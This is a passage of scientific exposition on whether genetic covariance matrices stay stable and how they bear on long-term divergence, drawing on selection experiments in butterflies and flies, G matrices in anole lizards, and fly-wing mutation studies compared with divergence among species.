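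Once artificial selection stopped, the slopes moved back towards their starting values. The rates that Bolstad and colleagues fitted imply that about three-quarters of the change was gone after 15 generations. They estimated, with a wide margin of error, that the separation of alleles that selection had brought together could explain only 14 to 20% of the response. They concluded that natural selection in the laboratory had probably reversed the rest.

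The selection that reversed the change in slope might have acted on the wings themselves, for example if flies with odd wings court or fly badly. A parallel experiment makes this less likely. Bolstad and colleagues also selected for longer or shorter veins at a given wing size, and in seven generations average vein length rose by 8.5% in one line and fell by 6.5% in the other. These wings were further from the normal shape than those of the slope lines, yet they reverted much less. Over 16 generations without selection, the long-veined line lost about a quarter of its change and the short-veined line about a twentieth. Bolstad and colleagues therefore inferred, by elimination, that the alleles that changed the slope also did harm elsewhere in the body through pleiotropy, but they did not identify the harm.

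*Tipping the scales*, a second experiment on the same species, selected on the scaling between wing size and body size and found that its slope can evolve independently of average wing size. Such slopes can therefore vary genetically in more than one part of the fly's growth, and a lack of this variation seems a poor explanation for why they change so little over millions of years.

### Missing or costly

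The butterflies' wing proportions are compatible with the gambit. If a male with altered wings loses two-thirds of his matings, ordinary wings are optimal once mating success is counted. The fly slopes are harder to reconcile with the gambit. By Sztepanacz's distinction, the harm seems to come from side effects of the alleles rather than from the slope itself, so the existing slope may not be optimal. Bolstad and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that mutations that compensate for the harm could let selection improve the scaling over long periods.

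The defence also becomes too easy if any failure to evolve counts as evidence of an unknown fitness disadvantage. Researchers have to find the disadvantage, and some disadvantages can look like a lack of variation. If an allele that makes one eyespot black and another gold killed the caterpillar, the breeder would never see such a butterfly, and the line would fail to respond just as if the allele did not exist. Researchers can check for this by counting deaths before adulthood. Frankino and colleagues did so when their large-hindwing lines stalled, and found that as many butterflies emerged from their pupae as in the other lines.

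If a line has stopped responding to artificial selection because it lacks genetic variation, new alleles from mutation or another population should let it respond again. If the variation is present but the selected alleles reduce fitness, the line should revert when artificial selection stops, and its members should have fewer offspring than the controls when the two compete.

Even when animals with an altered trait have lower fitness, the cause may be other effects of the alleles rather than the trait itself. In the greenhouse trials, all the males came from the same crosses, which evened out their genetic backgrounds, but males with altered wings still carried more of the alleles that alter wings. Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the trait without changing the genes. Allen and colleagues were able to shrink an eyespot by piercing its centre with a needle a few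 hours after pupation, and the same technique could be used to give ordinary butterflies mismatched eyespots. If predators and mates treated these butterflies no differently from unaltered ones, and the piercing itself did no harm, any loss of fitness found only in butterflies bred for mismatched eyespots would have to come from side effects of the alleles.

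## The persistence of genetic correlations in anole lizards

The breeding experiments on butterflies and flies lasted a few dozen generations at most. Schluter's proposal that evolution has followed g_max for millions of years requires genetic correlations to last much longer. Lande's equation uses one G matrix to predict one generation of change, but G can itself evolve. Anoles, which are small tropical lizards, provide one of the longest tests of how much G changes, because biologists have estimated it in seven Caribbean species whose lineages separated 20 to 40 million years ago.

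### What changes a G matrix

If a biologist plots the inherited values of two traits for every individual in a population, the points form a cloud. The cloud is round when the traits are uncorrelated and equally variable, and long and narrow when they have a strong genetic correlation, with g_max as its long axis. *Understanding the Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix* (Arnold, Bürger and colleagues, 2008) describes how selection, drift and mutation change this cloud each generation. Stabilizing selection trims it, most in the direction where fitness falls fastest. Drift, the effect of chance on which individuals become parents, shrinks it on average by a fraction 1/(2N) in a population with N breeding adults, and also distorts it at random. Mutation restores the lost variation. The effects of new mutations form their own cloud, which biologists describe with the M matrix, a table of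 mutational variances and covariances.

Migration stretches the cloud towards the average of the immigrants' original population. Recombination weakens correlations that come from linkage. *Pleiotropy or linkage?* reports simulations over 50,000 generations in which pairs of linked genes that each affected one trait maintained as strong a correlation as pleiotropic genes only when mutation was frequent. For mutations of small effect, that meant at least one mutation per 10,000 gene copies per generation. Long-lasting correlations are therefore more likely to come from pleiotropy.

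The environment can change G within a generation, without any change in allele frequencies, because alleles have different effects in different conditions. In King's sand crickets, for example, the genetic correlation between flight muscle and ovaries changed with diet.

According to *How does the strength of selection influence genetic correlations?*, genetic correlations in randomly mating populations should, in theory, come mainly from mutation that tends to change two traits together and from correlational selection, which favours certain combinations of trait values. If both stay the same for long enough, they can keep G stable.

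### Simulating a wobbling matrix

Jones, Arnold and Bürger (2003) simulated these forces in *Stability of the G-matrix in a population experiencing pleiotropic mutation, stabilizing selection*, because the mathematics of them acting together is too hard to solve. Their model population had two traits and 50 genes, and every gene affected both traits. They could set the correlation between a mutation's two effects. They could also make the fitness peak round or stretch it into a diagonal ridge, so that selection favoured individuals whose two traits matched. They let the population settle for 10,000 generations, then tracked G for 2,000 more. The table gives the average angle by which g_max turned per generation, for the smallest and largest populations.

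| Correlation in selection | Correlation in mutation | Turn with 342 effective breeders | Turn with 2,731 effective breeders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.1° | 7.6° |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.5° | 1.2° |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.6° | 1.7° |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.3° | 0.6° |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7° | 0.3° |

Correlated mutation stabilized the axis in populations of both sizes, while correlational selection alone had much effect only in the larger one. When the two acted in opposite directions, the axis became unstable. The total amount of genetic variance depended mainly on population size. In the smallest population, it fluctuated by 5% or more per generation, even when the axis hardly moved.

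A turn of 9° per generation matters less than its size suggests, because it occurred where the cloud was fairly round. The smaller eigenvalue averaged 63% of the larger, so no direction had much more variance than another. With both correlations at 0.9, the smaller eigenvalue was only 5% of the larger. The matrices that deflect evolution most therefore also last longest. Jones and colleagues expected correlations between the left and right sides of the body to be very stable, and those between components of fitness, such as survival and fertility, to be unstable.

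The optimum stayed still in these runs. Jones, Arnold and Burger (2004) let it move in *Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix on a Landscape*, and found that directional selection can make G more stable. According to Arnold and colleagues, G became more stable when the optimum moved along the ridge and less stable when it moved across the ridge.

A moving optimum for one trait can also keep a genetically correlated trait away from its own optimum, even when that second optimum is fixed. In the two-trait example from the sticklebacks, each trait has a variance of 1, the covariance is 0.8 and the round fitness peak has a variance of 10. If the optimum for trait 1 rises by 0.02 units per generation and the optimum for trait 2 stays put, the population must change by Gβ = (0.02, 0) each generation to keep pace, which requires β = (0.056, −0.044). Each gradient is the distance from the trait's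 mean to its optimum divided by 10, so trait 1 trails its optimum by 0.56 units and trait 2 sits 0.44 units above its own. An optimality model of trait 2 would therefore be wrong for as long as the optimum for trait 1 kept moving.

### Comparing two matrices

A matrix for eight traits has 36 distinct entries (eight variances and 28 covariances), and two estimates will never match exactly. Biologists therefore compare the features that matter for evolution.

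The simplest method, random skewers, calculates how both populations would respond to the same selection. The researcher draws a random selection gradient, multiplies it by each G matrix, and compares the two predicted responses. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 in both populations, but the covariance between them is 0.8 in one population and 0.2 in the other. Selection on trait 1 alone produces responses of (1, 0.8) and (1, 0.2), which point 27° apart. Equal selection on both traits produces responses in the same direction, though the first is 1.5 times as long. The researcher repeats the comparison for many random gradients and averages the results to show how differently the two populations would usually evolve.

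Krzanowski's common subspace analysis compares the directions that contain most of the variance in each population. It takes the leading eigenvectors of each population's matrix, usually half of them, and looks for directions that lie within the space spanned by every population's eigenvectors. Each direction's score is the sum over populations of cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the direction and that population's space. With seven populations, a score of 7 means that the direction lies within all seven spaces. The six populations in *Introduced populations of ragweed show as much evolutionary potential as native populations* shared their main directions of genetic variation by this method. The method does not compare the amount of variance in each direction, so two matrices can get a perfect score even if one has twice as much variance as the other.

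The genetic covariance tensor fills that gap by searching for the differences in G among populations. It treats the entries of G as traits and the populations as individuals, and measures how the entries vary together across populations. An eigenvalue analysis then finds the pattern of change that accounts for most of the difference, and the combination of traits whose genetic variance differs most. Aguirre, Hine and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing G*, applied all three methods to lines of *Drosophila serrata* and judged the tensor likely to be the most widely useful.

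Arnold and colleagues surveyed 31 studies that used an older series of tests to check whether matrices are equal, proportional, or alike only in their axes. Matrices shared at least one axis in 74% of comparisons between populations of a species and 78% of comparisons between species. This is weaker evidence of stability than the percentages suggest, because they include matrices that shared only one axis, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

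### Seven species on three islands

Anoles have separately evolved a similar set of habitat specialists, called ecomorphs, on each large Caribbean island. Trunk-ground anoles have long legs, trunk-crown anoles have short ones, and grass-bush anoles have narrow bodies and fairly long hind legs. Selection has clearly shaped these forms, and the species have had tens of millions of years to reach their optima. McGlothlin, Kobiela and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance*, therefore had good reason to doubt that the differences between species would still follow g_max.

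They collected three species from Puerto Rico, two from Jamaica and two of Cuban ancestry from South Bimini in the Bahamas. In the laboratory, they mated many of the males to more than one female, because half-siblings with different mothers resemble each other through their father's genes alone. They raised 2,904 young from 512 mothers and X-rayed them at up to four ages. They used the 9,369 images to measure the jaw, the widths of the head, chest and pelvis, and four limb bones. They then estimated G for each species after adjusting for body length.

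The matrices had changed, mostly in the amount of genetic variance (a coefficient of variation of 27% between species). The share of that variance along g_max differed little (7.5%). The angle between two species' g_max ranged from 12° to 47°. Only 5% of random pairs of directions are closer than 47.6°, so all of these angles were smaller than chance would usually produce, though the largest was only just below the threshold. If selection moved one species along its own g_max, only about 70% of that change would lie along the g_max of a species whose g_max was 47° away.

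The common subspace analysis found a direction that all seven species shared almost perfectly, with a score of 6.94 out of 7. This direction was mainly overall limb length and accounted for 46% to 61% of the genetic variance in each species. A second direction, mainly body and head width, scored 6.56. The third and fourth scored 5.89 and 4.32. These scores are weaker evidence of similarity, because the eight scores average 3.5 however different the species are, and the highest ones exceed that average even for unrelated matrices.

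The species' average proportions differ mainly along one direction, which accounts for 73.5% of their divergence. The shared limb-length direction lay 21° from it, and fewer than one in a thousand pairs of random directions would be that close. Schluter's oldest pair of species had separated about four million years ago, so the anoles extend the pattern to a period roughly ten times as long.

The tensor helps explain how the alignment persisted as G changed. Almost half of the difference among the seven matrices was a change in overall size, and a single combination of limb bones accounted for 41% of it. That combination lay about 30° from the shared limb-length direction. The matrices therefore differed mostly in the amount of variance along their long axis, and much less in orientation. The two species from South Bimini had the least genetic variance, as expected under drift if populations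 on that small island are smaller.

Two of the species had fewer than 170 young each, too few to estimate G precisely. Similar matrices in living species also do not prove that G stayed the same over the millions of years since they diverged. But the species come from three island lineages that evolved separately, and if the main axis of G had often turned far from its starting direction, it would be unlikely to be the same in all of them.

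### Where G has changed faster

Some studies have found much less stability. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* argues that drift and mutation alone prevent G from staying constant even for tens to hundreds of generations, because they rotate it unpredictably. Mats Björklund and colleagues reported in 2013 that G had changed rapidly and unpredictably in a wild bird population over 25 years.

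*G-matrix stability in clinally diverging populations of an annual weed* (Henry and Stinchcombe, 2023) contrasts two studies of fruit flies that found different results along the same stretch of Australia. In *D. melanogaster*, G for body size and tolerance of heat and dry air did not differ between populations. In *D. serrata*, G for the waxes that females use to choose mates differed significantly among nine populations. Jones and colleagues had predicted that G would be unstable for traits under persistent directional selection, and female choice may impose such selection on the waxes. But the two studies support that explanation only weakly, because they also used different species.

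Henry and Stinchcombe studied a morning glory, *Ipomoea hederacea*, whose flowering time and flower width change with latitude across the eastern United States. They compared two populations at the northern edge of its range with two in North Carolina. G seemed likely to differ between them, because small numbers, drift and strong selection at the edge should all alter it. The researchers grew 2,133 plants from 199 self-fertilized families and measured five traits. To estimate how much the matrices would differ through sampling error alone, they randomly shuffled the plants among families 1,000 times and re-estimated the matrices each time.

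The northern and southern matrices showed little clear difference, but g_max did not line up with the direction in which the populations had diverged. The researchers conclude that genetic architecture constrains divergence in this plant, since the populations have less variance in the direction of divergence than along g_max. They still diverged in that direction, so a stable G does not guarantee that evolution will follow g_max. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance* reports the opposite result for the tree *Eucalyptus globulus*, as its title indicates.

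Changes in G with the environment may be at least as important as differences in G between populations. Henry and Stinchcombe cite a 2015 survey by Corlett Wood and Edmund Brodie, who found that a new environment often changed G at least as much as the drift, selection and mutation that had separated two populations. Biologists usually study such effects by estimating a separate matrix for each of a few conditions, such as low and high food, but this works badly for conditions that vary continuously.

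Martin, in *Covariance reaction norms*, proposes letting every entry of G depend on the environment through an equation. The covariance between two traits might be

σ₁₂(x) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x²

where x is the environment and the model estimates the three coefficients from the data. With two traits and two interacting environmental factors, the method needs 18 coefficients, whereas a standard alternative that fits a separate curve to each individual needs 78 variances and covariances. It can also work when researchers have measured each animal only once.

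Martin applied the method to meerkats, which share the work of raising young. In larger groups, the genetic covariances shifted so that animals specialized more in either babysitting or foraging and feeding pups. In a hypothetical example, the genetic covariance between two tasks is 0.1 in groups of five and −0.1 in groups of 15. A biologist who pooled the two kinds of group would find no covariance and might conclude that the tasks could evolve independently, which would be wrong for both group sizes.

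For body proportions within a species, it is still reasonable to treat G as roughly constant. Mattila, Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *The potential for evolutionary rescue in an Arctic seashore plant*, reach that judgement but describe the general question as unresolved. The assumption is much riskier for behaviour, or for any population that has just moved to new conditions. The anole result is also compatible with rapid change, since an axis of G can shift from year to year and still point in much the same direction on average for millions of years.

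### Obstacle or adaptation

The anoles' long alignment would be easy to explain if selection had shaped G as well as the lizards' traits. Edmund Brodie, a member of the anole team, found a clear case of correlational selection in garter snakes. Striped snakes survived better if they fled in a straight line, while blotched snakes survived better if they kept reversing direction. Fleeing straight probably helps striped snakes because a moving stripe makes speed hard to judge. Pattern and escape behaviour are also genetically correlated in these snakes, in the direction this selection favours. Theorists have long predicted that traits that work together should come to vary together genetically, and that other traits should become independent.

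Such a correlation can help or hinder a population, depending on where the optimum moves next. Suppose fitness forms a ridge, falling away as a bell curve with a variance of 100 along the ridge and 10 across it. A population with a genetic variance of 1 in both directions loses about 5% of its average fitness to inherited departures from the optimum. If the same total variance lies mostly along the ridge, at 1.8 and 0.2, the loss is only about 2%, because fewer offspring inherit badly matched traits. The correlation is therefore an advantage while the optimum stays on the ridge. It becomes an obstacle if the optimum shifts across the ridge, even though selection may have produced it, because the correlated population then closes only 2% of the distance to the new optimum in each generation, compared with 10% for the uncorrelated one.

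Selection seems able to shape G in this way, but not strongly in the short term. In the simulations by Jones and colleagues, when mutational effects were uncorrelated, a correlation of 0.75 in selection produced a genetic correlation of only 0.16 in the smallest population and 0.41 in the largest. Arnold and colleagues describe later simulations in which the pattern of mutation could also evolve. It gradually came to match the fitness ridge, which made G even more stable. However, the researchers built a variable mutational correlation into that model, whereas in real organisms it would have to arise from interactions between genes.

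McGlothlin and colleagues think selection is a more plausible cause of the alignment in anoles than constraint, though they cannot rule out either. Competition between species may have repeatedly shifted the optimal leg length, and in simulations such shifts lengthen G in the same direction. On the constraint explanation, which matches Schluter's, anoles tended to reach the peaks closest to g_max, and these differed mainly in leg length. Each species could then be well adapted, and an optimality model could explain each ecomorph's legs but not why anoles diversified in leg length rather than in other traits.

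If selection shapes G, species of the same ecomorph on different islands should have similar matrices. In 2022 McGlothlin's team reported that the overall structure of G had not converged in this way, and that closely related species had similar matrices even when they lived in different habitats. Some details had converged. Genetic correlations between the limbs and the rest of the body were weaker in the long-legged trunk-ground species, as expected if selection had repeatedly changed the legs alone. Anole Annals' *Evolution meeting 2011 evolution of genetic architecture during adaptive radiation* (2011) describes an early talk on the project in which McGlothlin drew a stronger conclusion, that "natural selection shapes its own constraints".

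The 2022 result supports that conclusion for particular correlations but does not explain the shared limb-length axis. All the ecomorphs might face selection that keeps their limb bones in proportion, or mutations that lengthen one limb bone might usually lengthen the others. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure the effects of new mutations before selection acts on them, which McGlothlin and colleagues could not do in anoles.

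## Genetic variation and species divergence in fly wings

In fruit flies, unlike anoles, biologists have been able to measure the effects of new mutations. In *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) compared the variation that new mutations produce in wings with the genetic variation in a living population and with the differences among more than a hundred species. Wings varied mostly in the same directions at all three levels. Yet the species had diverged at least ten thousand times more slowly than they would have through mutation and chance alone.

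### Wings at three levels

The veins of a fruit fly's wing meet or end at 12 points that biologists can find in almost any species. Each point has two coordinates, which gives 24 numbers per wing. A computer then shifts, rotates and scales each wing to fit a common outline, leaving 20 independent measures of shape. Overall size is the 21st measure.

The researchers measured the effects of mutation in lines descended from two inbred strains of *Drosophila melanogaster*. Flies within a strain are almost genetically identical, so inherited differences that later build up between its lines come from new mutations. The researchers used these differences to estimate the M matrix, which describes how much variance mutation adds in each generation. They estimated the G matrix from family resemblance in 17,323 wings from one Florida population. To study divergence between species, they measured 21,138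 wings from 117 kinds of fly, nearly all of them drosophilids, the family that includes *Drosophila*. The family's common ancestor lived about 40 million years ago. They used the evolutionary tree to estimate how fast the species had diverged in each direction and summarized these rates in an R matrix.

They then compared the matrices along a shared set of directions in the space of wing shapes, fitting the equation

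log R = log k + b log M

where R and M are the variances in a given direction and k is a constant. If the exponent b is 1, a direction with twice as much mutational variance diverges twice as fast. If b is 0, mutational variance makes no difference. The estimate was 1.02, and mutation accounted for 92% of the variation in divergence rate among directions. The exponent for G on M was 0.91, with 98% of the variation accounted for. The match was looser, with an exponent of 0.78 and 67% accounted for, when the researchers estimated M from flies with only one copy of each mutation.

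### Why the match is a puzzle

Over a million years, the variance in wing shape among the fly species grew by as much as mutation produces in 187 generations. Without selection, it should grow by twice the mutational variance each generation. At ten generations a year, that is 20 million times the mutational variance in a million years, so the actual rate is about 100,000 times lower. Houle and colleagues put the gap more cautiously, at over 10,000-fold. The flies have enough genetic variation to diverge faster. A million years of divergence amounts to about 0.7 genetic standard deviations, and breeders have shifted wing shape by several in tens of generations.

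A shortage of variation could explain why species differ most in the directions where mutation produces the most variation, but not why they differ so little. Stabilizing selection could explain why they have diverged so slowly, but it should weaken the match between mutation and divergence, because populations that have had time to reach their optima will differ only as much as those optima do.

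Each possible cause of divergence implies a particular value of the exponent b. Under drift, the variance among populations grows in proportion to their genetic variance, so b is 1. Under directional selection, the response is proportional to genetic variance, so the variance of the responses is proportional to the square of genetic variance, and b is 2. If populations keep up with their optima, genetic variance does not affect where they end up, and b is 0. Houle and colleagues compared these predictions with the wing data.

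| Process | Exponent | Speed of divergence | Resemblance between related species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation and drift | 1 | High | Strong |
| Directional selection that fluctuates | 2 | High | Strong |
| Optimum that wanders slowly without limit | About 0 | Low | Strong |
| Optimum that fluctuates around a fixed value at intermediate speed | 0 to 1 | Low | Weak |
| Fly wings | About 1 | Low | Strong |

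None of the nine models they considered fitted all three observations. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* cites a similar match between mutation and divergence in nematode embryo size, over 100 million years. Masahito Tsuboi and colleagues named the general problem the "paradox of predictability" in a 2024 review. If a shortage of variation causes the match, the match should fade as biologists compare more distant relatives, which have had longer to reach their optima, but in fly wings it has lasted tens of millions of years.

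### A dispute about the method

The match might be partly an artefact of the directions chosen for the comparison. Houle and colleagues used the main axes of the average of the two matrices, and Jiang and Zhang (2020) showed in *Fly wing evolution explained by a neutral model with mutational pleiotropy* that this choice can make two matrices appear to agree when they don't.

Suppose that mutation produces a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 at right angles to it, and that divergence has the same two variances but its long axis points 60° away. The long axis of the average of the two matrices lies halfway between their long axes, 30° from each. Along it, both matrices have a variance of 3.25, and at right angles to it both have 1.75, so they seem to match perfectly. But along the axes of mutation, the variances are 4 and 1 for mutation and 1.75 and 3.25 for divergence, so the species have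 diverged less in the direction where mutation produces more variance.

In Jiang and Zhang's simulations of fly evolution, the original method gave an exponent close to 1 whatever the true value. When they used the axes of M alone, the exponent for the real wings fell to 0.54. With that exponent, species would diverge about 45% faster along a direction with twice the mutational variance, rather than the 100% faster implied by an exponent of 1.

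Houle, Bolstad and Hansen (2020), in *Fly wing evolutionary rate is a near-isometric function of mutational variation*, accepted the criticism but found that the replacement was also biased. One reason is that estimated eigenvalues are biased for M, as they are for G. Along its own estimated axes, M looks more uneven than it is, which makes the exponent too low. The researchers instead took the axes from a third, independent matrix and concluded that their original findings were correct.

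### Accidents of development

In *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* (2023), Patrick Rohner and David Berger looked for the same pattern in variation not caused by genetic differences. A fly's left and right wings share the same genes and almost the same environment, so small differences between them come mainly from accidents of development. Rohner and Berger measured these differences in *Sepsis punctum*, a black scavenger fly whose ancestors split from those of fruit flies about 64 million years ago.

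In *S. punctum*, left and right wings differed most in the directions with the most genetic variance, and 36 related kinds of fly had also diverged most in those directions. Developmental noise in *S. punctum* accounted for 76% of the variation among directions in the M matrix of *D. melanogaster*. The developing wing seems to turn very different disturbances into similar changes of shape. For example, the two short veins that run across the wing form later than the long ones, and their position along the wing is especially variable.

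If this bias in development limited evolution, its influence should be clearest over short periods. *S. punctum* populations at different latitudes have evolved different wing shapes, probably as adaptations to climate. The direction of this difference accounted for 14% of the developmental noise, compared with 5% for a random direction. The populations differed mainly in the relative width of the wing, which developmental noise changes little. Local adaptation therefore matched the bias only modestly, even though differences that arose over millions of years matched it closely.

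*Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (Rohner and Berger, 2025) extended the comparison to 185 million years using wing shapes from photographs and drawings in identification guides. With axes from an independent matrix, divergence among 43 families scaled with mutational variation with an exponent of 0.66, and with developmental noise with an exponent of 0.61. The method that Jiang and Zhang criticized therefore does not fully explain the match between variation and divergence. Because both exponents are below 1, divergence may rise less than proportionally with variation.

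Rohner and Berger then estimated the direction and speed of change on each branch of the family tree. Wings did not change fastest on branches where the change ran in highly variable directions, contrary to what would be expected if a shortage of variation slowed evolution. The correlation between speed and alignment with these directions was −0.23 for variation from developmental noise and −0.15 for variation from mutation, significantly lower than in simulations of random wandering. Wings may have diverged more in variable directions because lineages evolved in those directions more often, not because they evolved faster when they did.

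### Whether selection shaped development

Rohner and Berger suspect that selection produced both the bias in development and the differences between species. Large and small wings may need different proportions to work well. Selection would then favour development in which size and shape change together, and species of different sizes would come to differ in the same way. Wing shape changes with size across 127 species, in a direction with much developmental noise. But when Rohner and Berger removed this effect of size, the exponents hardly changed (0.71 for mutation and 0.55 for noise), so selection for proportions that suit each size cannot be the whole explanation.

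Saito, Tsuboi and Takahashi (2025), in *Conserved wing shape variation across biological scales unveils dialectical relationships*, propose that shifts in the optimal wing shape over millions of years influence how the wing develops. They propose that development in turn determines which genetic variation a population has, and that this variation guides evolution over shorter periods.

They tested this with *Drosophila simulans*. If genetic variation constrains evolution, they expected the closest match to be between the G matrix and the differences among populations of one species. If past selection shaped development, they expected the closest match to be between developmental noise and the divergence of species. Noise accounted for 85% of the variation in species divergence among directions, whereas G accounted for 58% of the variation in population divergence. They concluded that the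 history of species had shaped developmental noise. If noise had instead shaped species divergence through genetic variation, errors would have weakened the relationship at each step.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Saito and colleagues acknowledge, noise and species divergence are their two most precise estimates. The noise estimate came from 7,654 wing measurements, but G came from 33 lines of flies and population divergence from 11 populations, so chance alone would weaken the match between G and population divergence. Poor estimates of G cannot weaken the link between noise and species divergence, since the species evolved with their real genetic variation, not the researchers' estimate of it. The results are compatible with a two-way influence, but they do not show which way it ran.

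### Harm elsewhere in the body

Houle and colleagues suggested another solution, that most mutations affecting the wing are also harmful and so never contribute to lasting change. The supply of useful variation would then be far smaller than M and G imply. But the match between variation and divergence would hold only if the harmful fraction were similar in every direction, which they considered implausible. When they used conditional evolvability, assuming that any change in the rest of the wing was harmful, the predicted response fell only about tenfold, so most of the harm would have to occur outside the wing.

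Jiang and Zhang turned this idea into a model that does not need equal fractions. In their model, wing shape does not affect fitness, but mutations that alter it also disturb other traits already at their optima. Selection removes most of these mutations, so wings evolve slowly. The few harmless ones accumulate without limit, so related species stay similar for a long time. Directions with more mutational variance probably involve more genes and more side effects, so a smaller fraction of their mutations is usable and the exponent stays below 1. In their simulated population of a million breeding adults, a mutation could not spread if it lowered fitness by more than one part in two million.

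Rohner and Berger looked for such harm in 71 lines of *S. punctum*, each descended from a single pair. They measured survival, development speed, body size, lifespan and early reproduction, and found that none of these was associated with wing shape. They note that the experiment could have missed weak effects, and a reduction in fitness of one part in two million would be far too small for any experiment to detect.

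A later and larger experiment did find an association. For *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings* (2026), Anneli Brändén and Stephen De Lisle put each *D. melanogaster* fly in a vial with a brown-eyed competitor of the same sex and a brown-eyed mate. They removed the adults after two days and used the offspring's eye colour to count how many were the tested fly's. They had complete records for 1,806 flies. Those with wing shapes further from the average had fewer offspring relative to their competitors. The effect was about ten times as strong in males as in females, which could explain why Rohner and Berger, who measured reproduction only in females, did not find it.

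Brändén and De Lisle think that the wings did not cause the difference. The flies had little need to fly in a vial, and 29 flies that lacked a cross-vein showed no loss of fitness. The researchers infer that the alleles behind unusual wings reduce fitness through their effects on other traits, as Bolstad and colleagues had inferred from their selection experiment on wing veins. But 29 flies are too few to rule out a substantial loss, since the interval around the estimate includes a 60% reduction in the odds of being a parent of a given offspring.

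A fly that would normally have produced half of the offspring in its vial could have produced little more than a quarter without the experiment detecting the difference.

The experiment also compared individual flies rather than genotypes. A poorly fed larva might grow into a weak male with unusual wings, whatever alleles it carried, so the link could be environmental, as it was in the zebra finches.

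Brändén and De Lisle then asked whether selection of this strength could account for 40 million years of slow divergence. They modelled species that drift apart while selection favours the same wing shape in all of them. The model reproduced the observed differences if each species had about 140 breeding adults, with an upper limit near 5,000. Without selection, the model needed nearly 20 million. Some estimates for wild fruit flies are in the hundreds, but others for *D. melanogaster* exceed a million. Selection this strong would also halve any departure from the favoured shape in about 4,000 generations, or 400 years, so close relatives should long ago have stopped being more alike than distant ones. Brändén and De Lisle acknowledge both problems.

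Their calculation probably also understates the pull. In Lande's equation, the strength of the pull is the curvature of fitness multiplied by the genetic variance, but they used only the curvature. Their figures imply an average genetic variance of about 13 per dimension, and including it would lower the required population to roughly ten adults. The model would also no longer predict more divergence in more variable directions. Jiang and Zhang's model avoids these difficulties because it has no best wing shape to return to. If unusual wings are only a sign of harmful alleles, this model is the more natural way to extend the experiment's result to millions of years.

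### Selection on size alone

Haoran Cai proposes in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (2026) that the important side effects are within the wing. If selection acts only on wing size and every mutation affects both size and shape, then removing a mutation because of its effect on size also removes its effect on shape. Shape then evolves slowly, even though no shape is better than another. The remaining change in shape follows the pattern of mutation, because mutation is still the source of all variation in shape.

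Cai's evidence that size is the target of selection is the ratio of each trait's genetic variance to the variance that mutation adds per generation. This ratio is the number of generations of mutation it would take to supply the population's genetic variance. It was 72 for size, the lowest of all 25 traits, and 347 for the median shape trait. Selection on size would produce this difference by removing variation in size fastest.

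To test whether such selection is enough, Cai simulated populations of 500 individuals with the real M matrix. Twenty populations evolved for 20,000 generations, each with an optimum size that moved at a different constant speed. Both genetic variance and divergence in shape came to match M. Strong selection on size made shape diverge about a hundred times more slowly than it did without selection.

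The match appeared equally well when Cai selected on a shape trait, so it is not evidence that size is special. The slowdown is also far smaller than the ten-thousandfold gap in nature. Cai notes that stronger selection or slower-moving optima would increase the slowdown, but nobody has measured whether selection on size is strong enough. Brändén and De Lisle's results count against size being the only target of selection, because flies with unusual wing shapes still did worse after the analysis accounted for wing size.

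The simulations did help separate this idea from selection for matching traits. If selection favoured the combinations that mutation tends to produce, G should be as uneven as M. If it acted mainly on size, it should remove variance along the longest axis of M and leave G more even than M. In data from *Drosophila serrata*, G is more even than M, as expected if selection acts mainly on size. But it is also more even than in any of the simulations, so something else must also affect it.

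### Living populations and fossils

Fly wings could be a special case. Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024), in *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, looked for the same relationship in many kinds of organisms and traits. They compared population averages for 280 traits in 33 species, and species averages for 130 traits. They also used 589 fossil series, each made up of age-ordered samples of one lineage, with gaps from 10 years to 7.6 million years.

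The researchers divided each trait's additive genetic variance by the square of its average so they could compare traits as different as petal length and body mass. Fossils do not show which differences were heritable, so they multiplied each fossil sample's variance by 0.33, the typical heritability of body measurements in the living species.

| Data | Extra divergence for 1% more evolvability | Variation in divergence accounted for |
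|---|---|---|
| Living populations | 0.46% | 30% |
| Fossil samples | 0.42% | 37% |
| Species | 0.36% | 12% |

These exponents can't be compared directly with the much higher one for fly wings because the scales differ. Houle and colleagues compared variances with variances, whereas Holstad and colleagues compared average distances with variances. A distance grows with the square root of a variance, so an exponent of 0.46 here corresponds to 0.92 on the scale used for wings. At 0.46, a trait with twice the evolvability had diverged about 38% further among populations.

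The researchers considered many explanations and rejected most of them as the general cause.

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Interbreeding between populations | Fossil samples show the same pattern, although they come from different times |
| Direct effects of different environments | The pattern persists among populations raised in the same conditions |
| Stabilizing selection that shaped the genetic variance | Its strength would have to differ at least 10,000-fold among traits |
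| Drift | Divergence does not build up steadily with time |
| Slow response to steady selection | A typical trait could diverge by the median 5% in 29 generations, but the median gap between fossil samples is 35,115 years |
| Genetic links with body size | Holding size constant lowers evolvability by only 43% |

The evidence against genetic links is the least complete, because the researchers could hold only size constant. They allow that links with other traits might reduce evolvability much further. They also reject, as a general explanation, Rohner and Berger's preferred account of fly wings, in which selection shaped both variation and divergence. They do so partly because selection would need time to reshape genetic variation, yet the relationship between variation and divergence is weaker among species than among populations. This argument is less convincing for wings, where the two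 match closely even among families.

Their own proposal is that optima fluctuate quickly within a limited range. A population with high evolvability follows each movement closely, while one with low evolvability has hardly begun to respond before the optimum turns back. Populations sampled at different times or places therefore differ more in traits with high evolvability, yet the differences do not accumulate. In this model the variance among populations is

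D = Vr/(r + a)

where V is the variance of the optimum, a is the rate at which it returns to its long-run average, and r is the rate at which a population closes the gap to the optimum. Because r is proportional to evolvability, the formula predicts how divergence should depend on it.

| r as a multiple of a | Variance among populations, as a share of V | Extra divergence for 1% more evolvability | Typical distance from the optimum, in standard deviations of the optimum |
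|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.45% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.05% | 0.30 |

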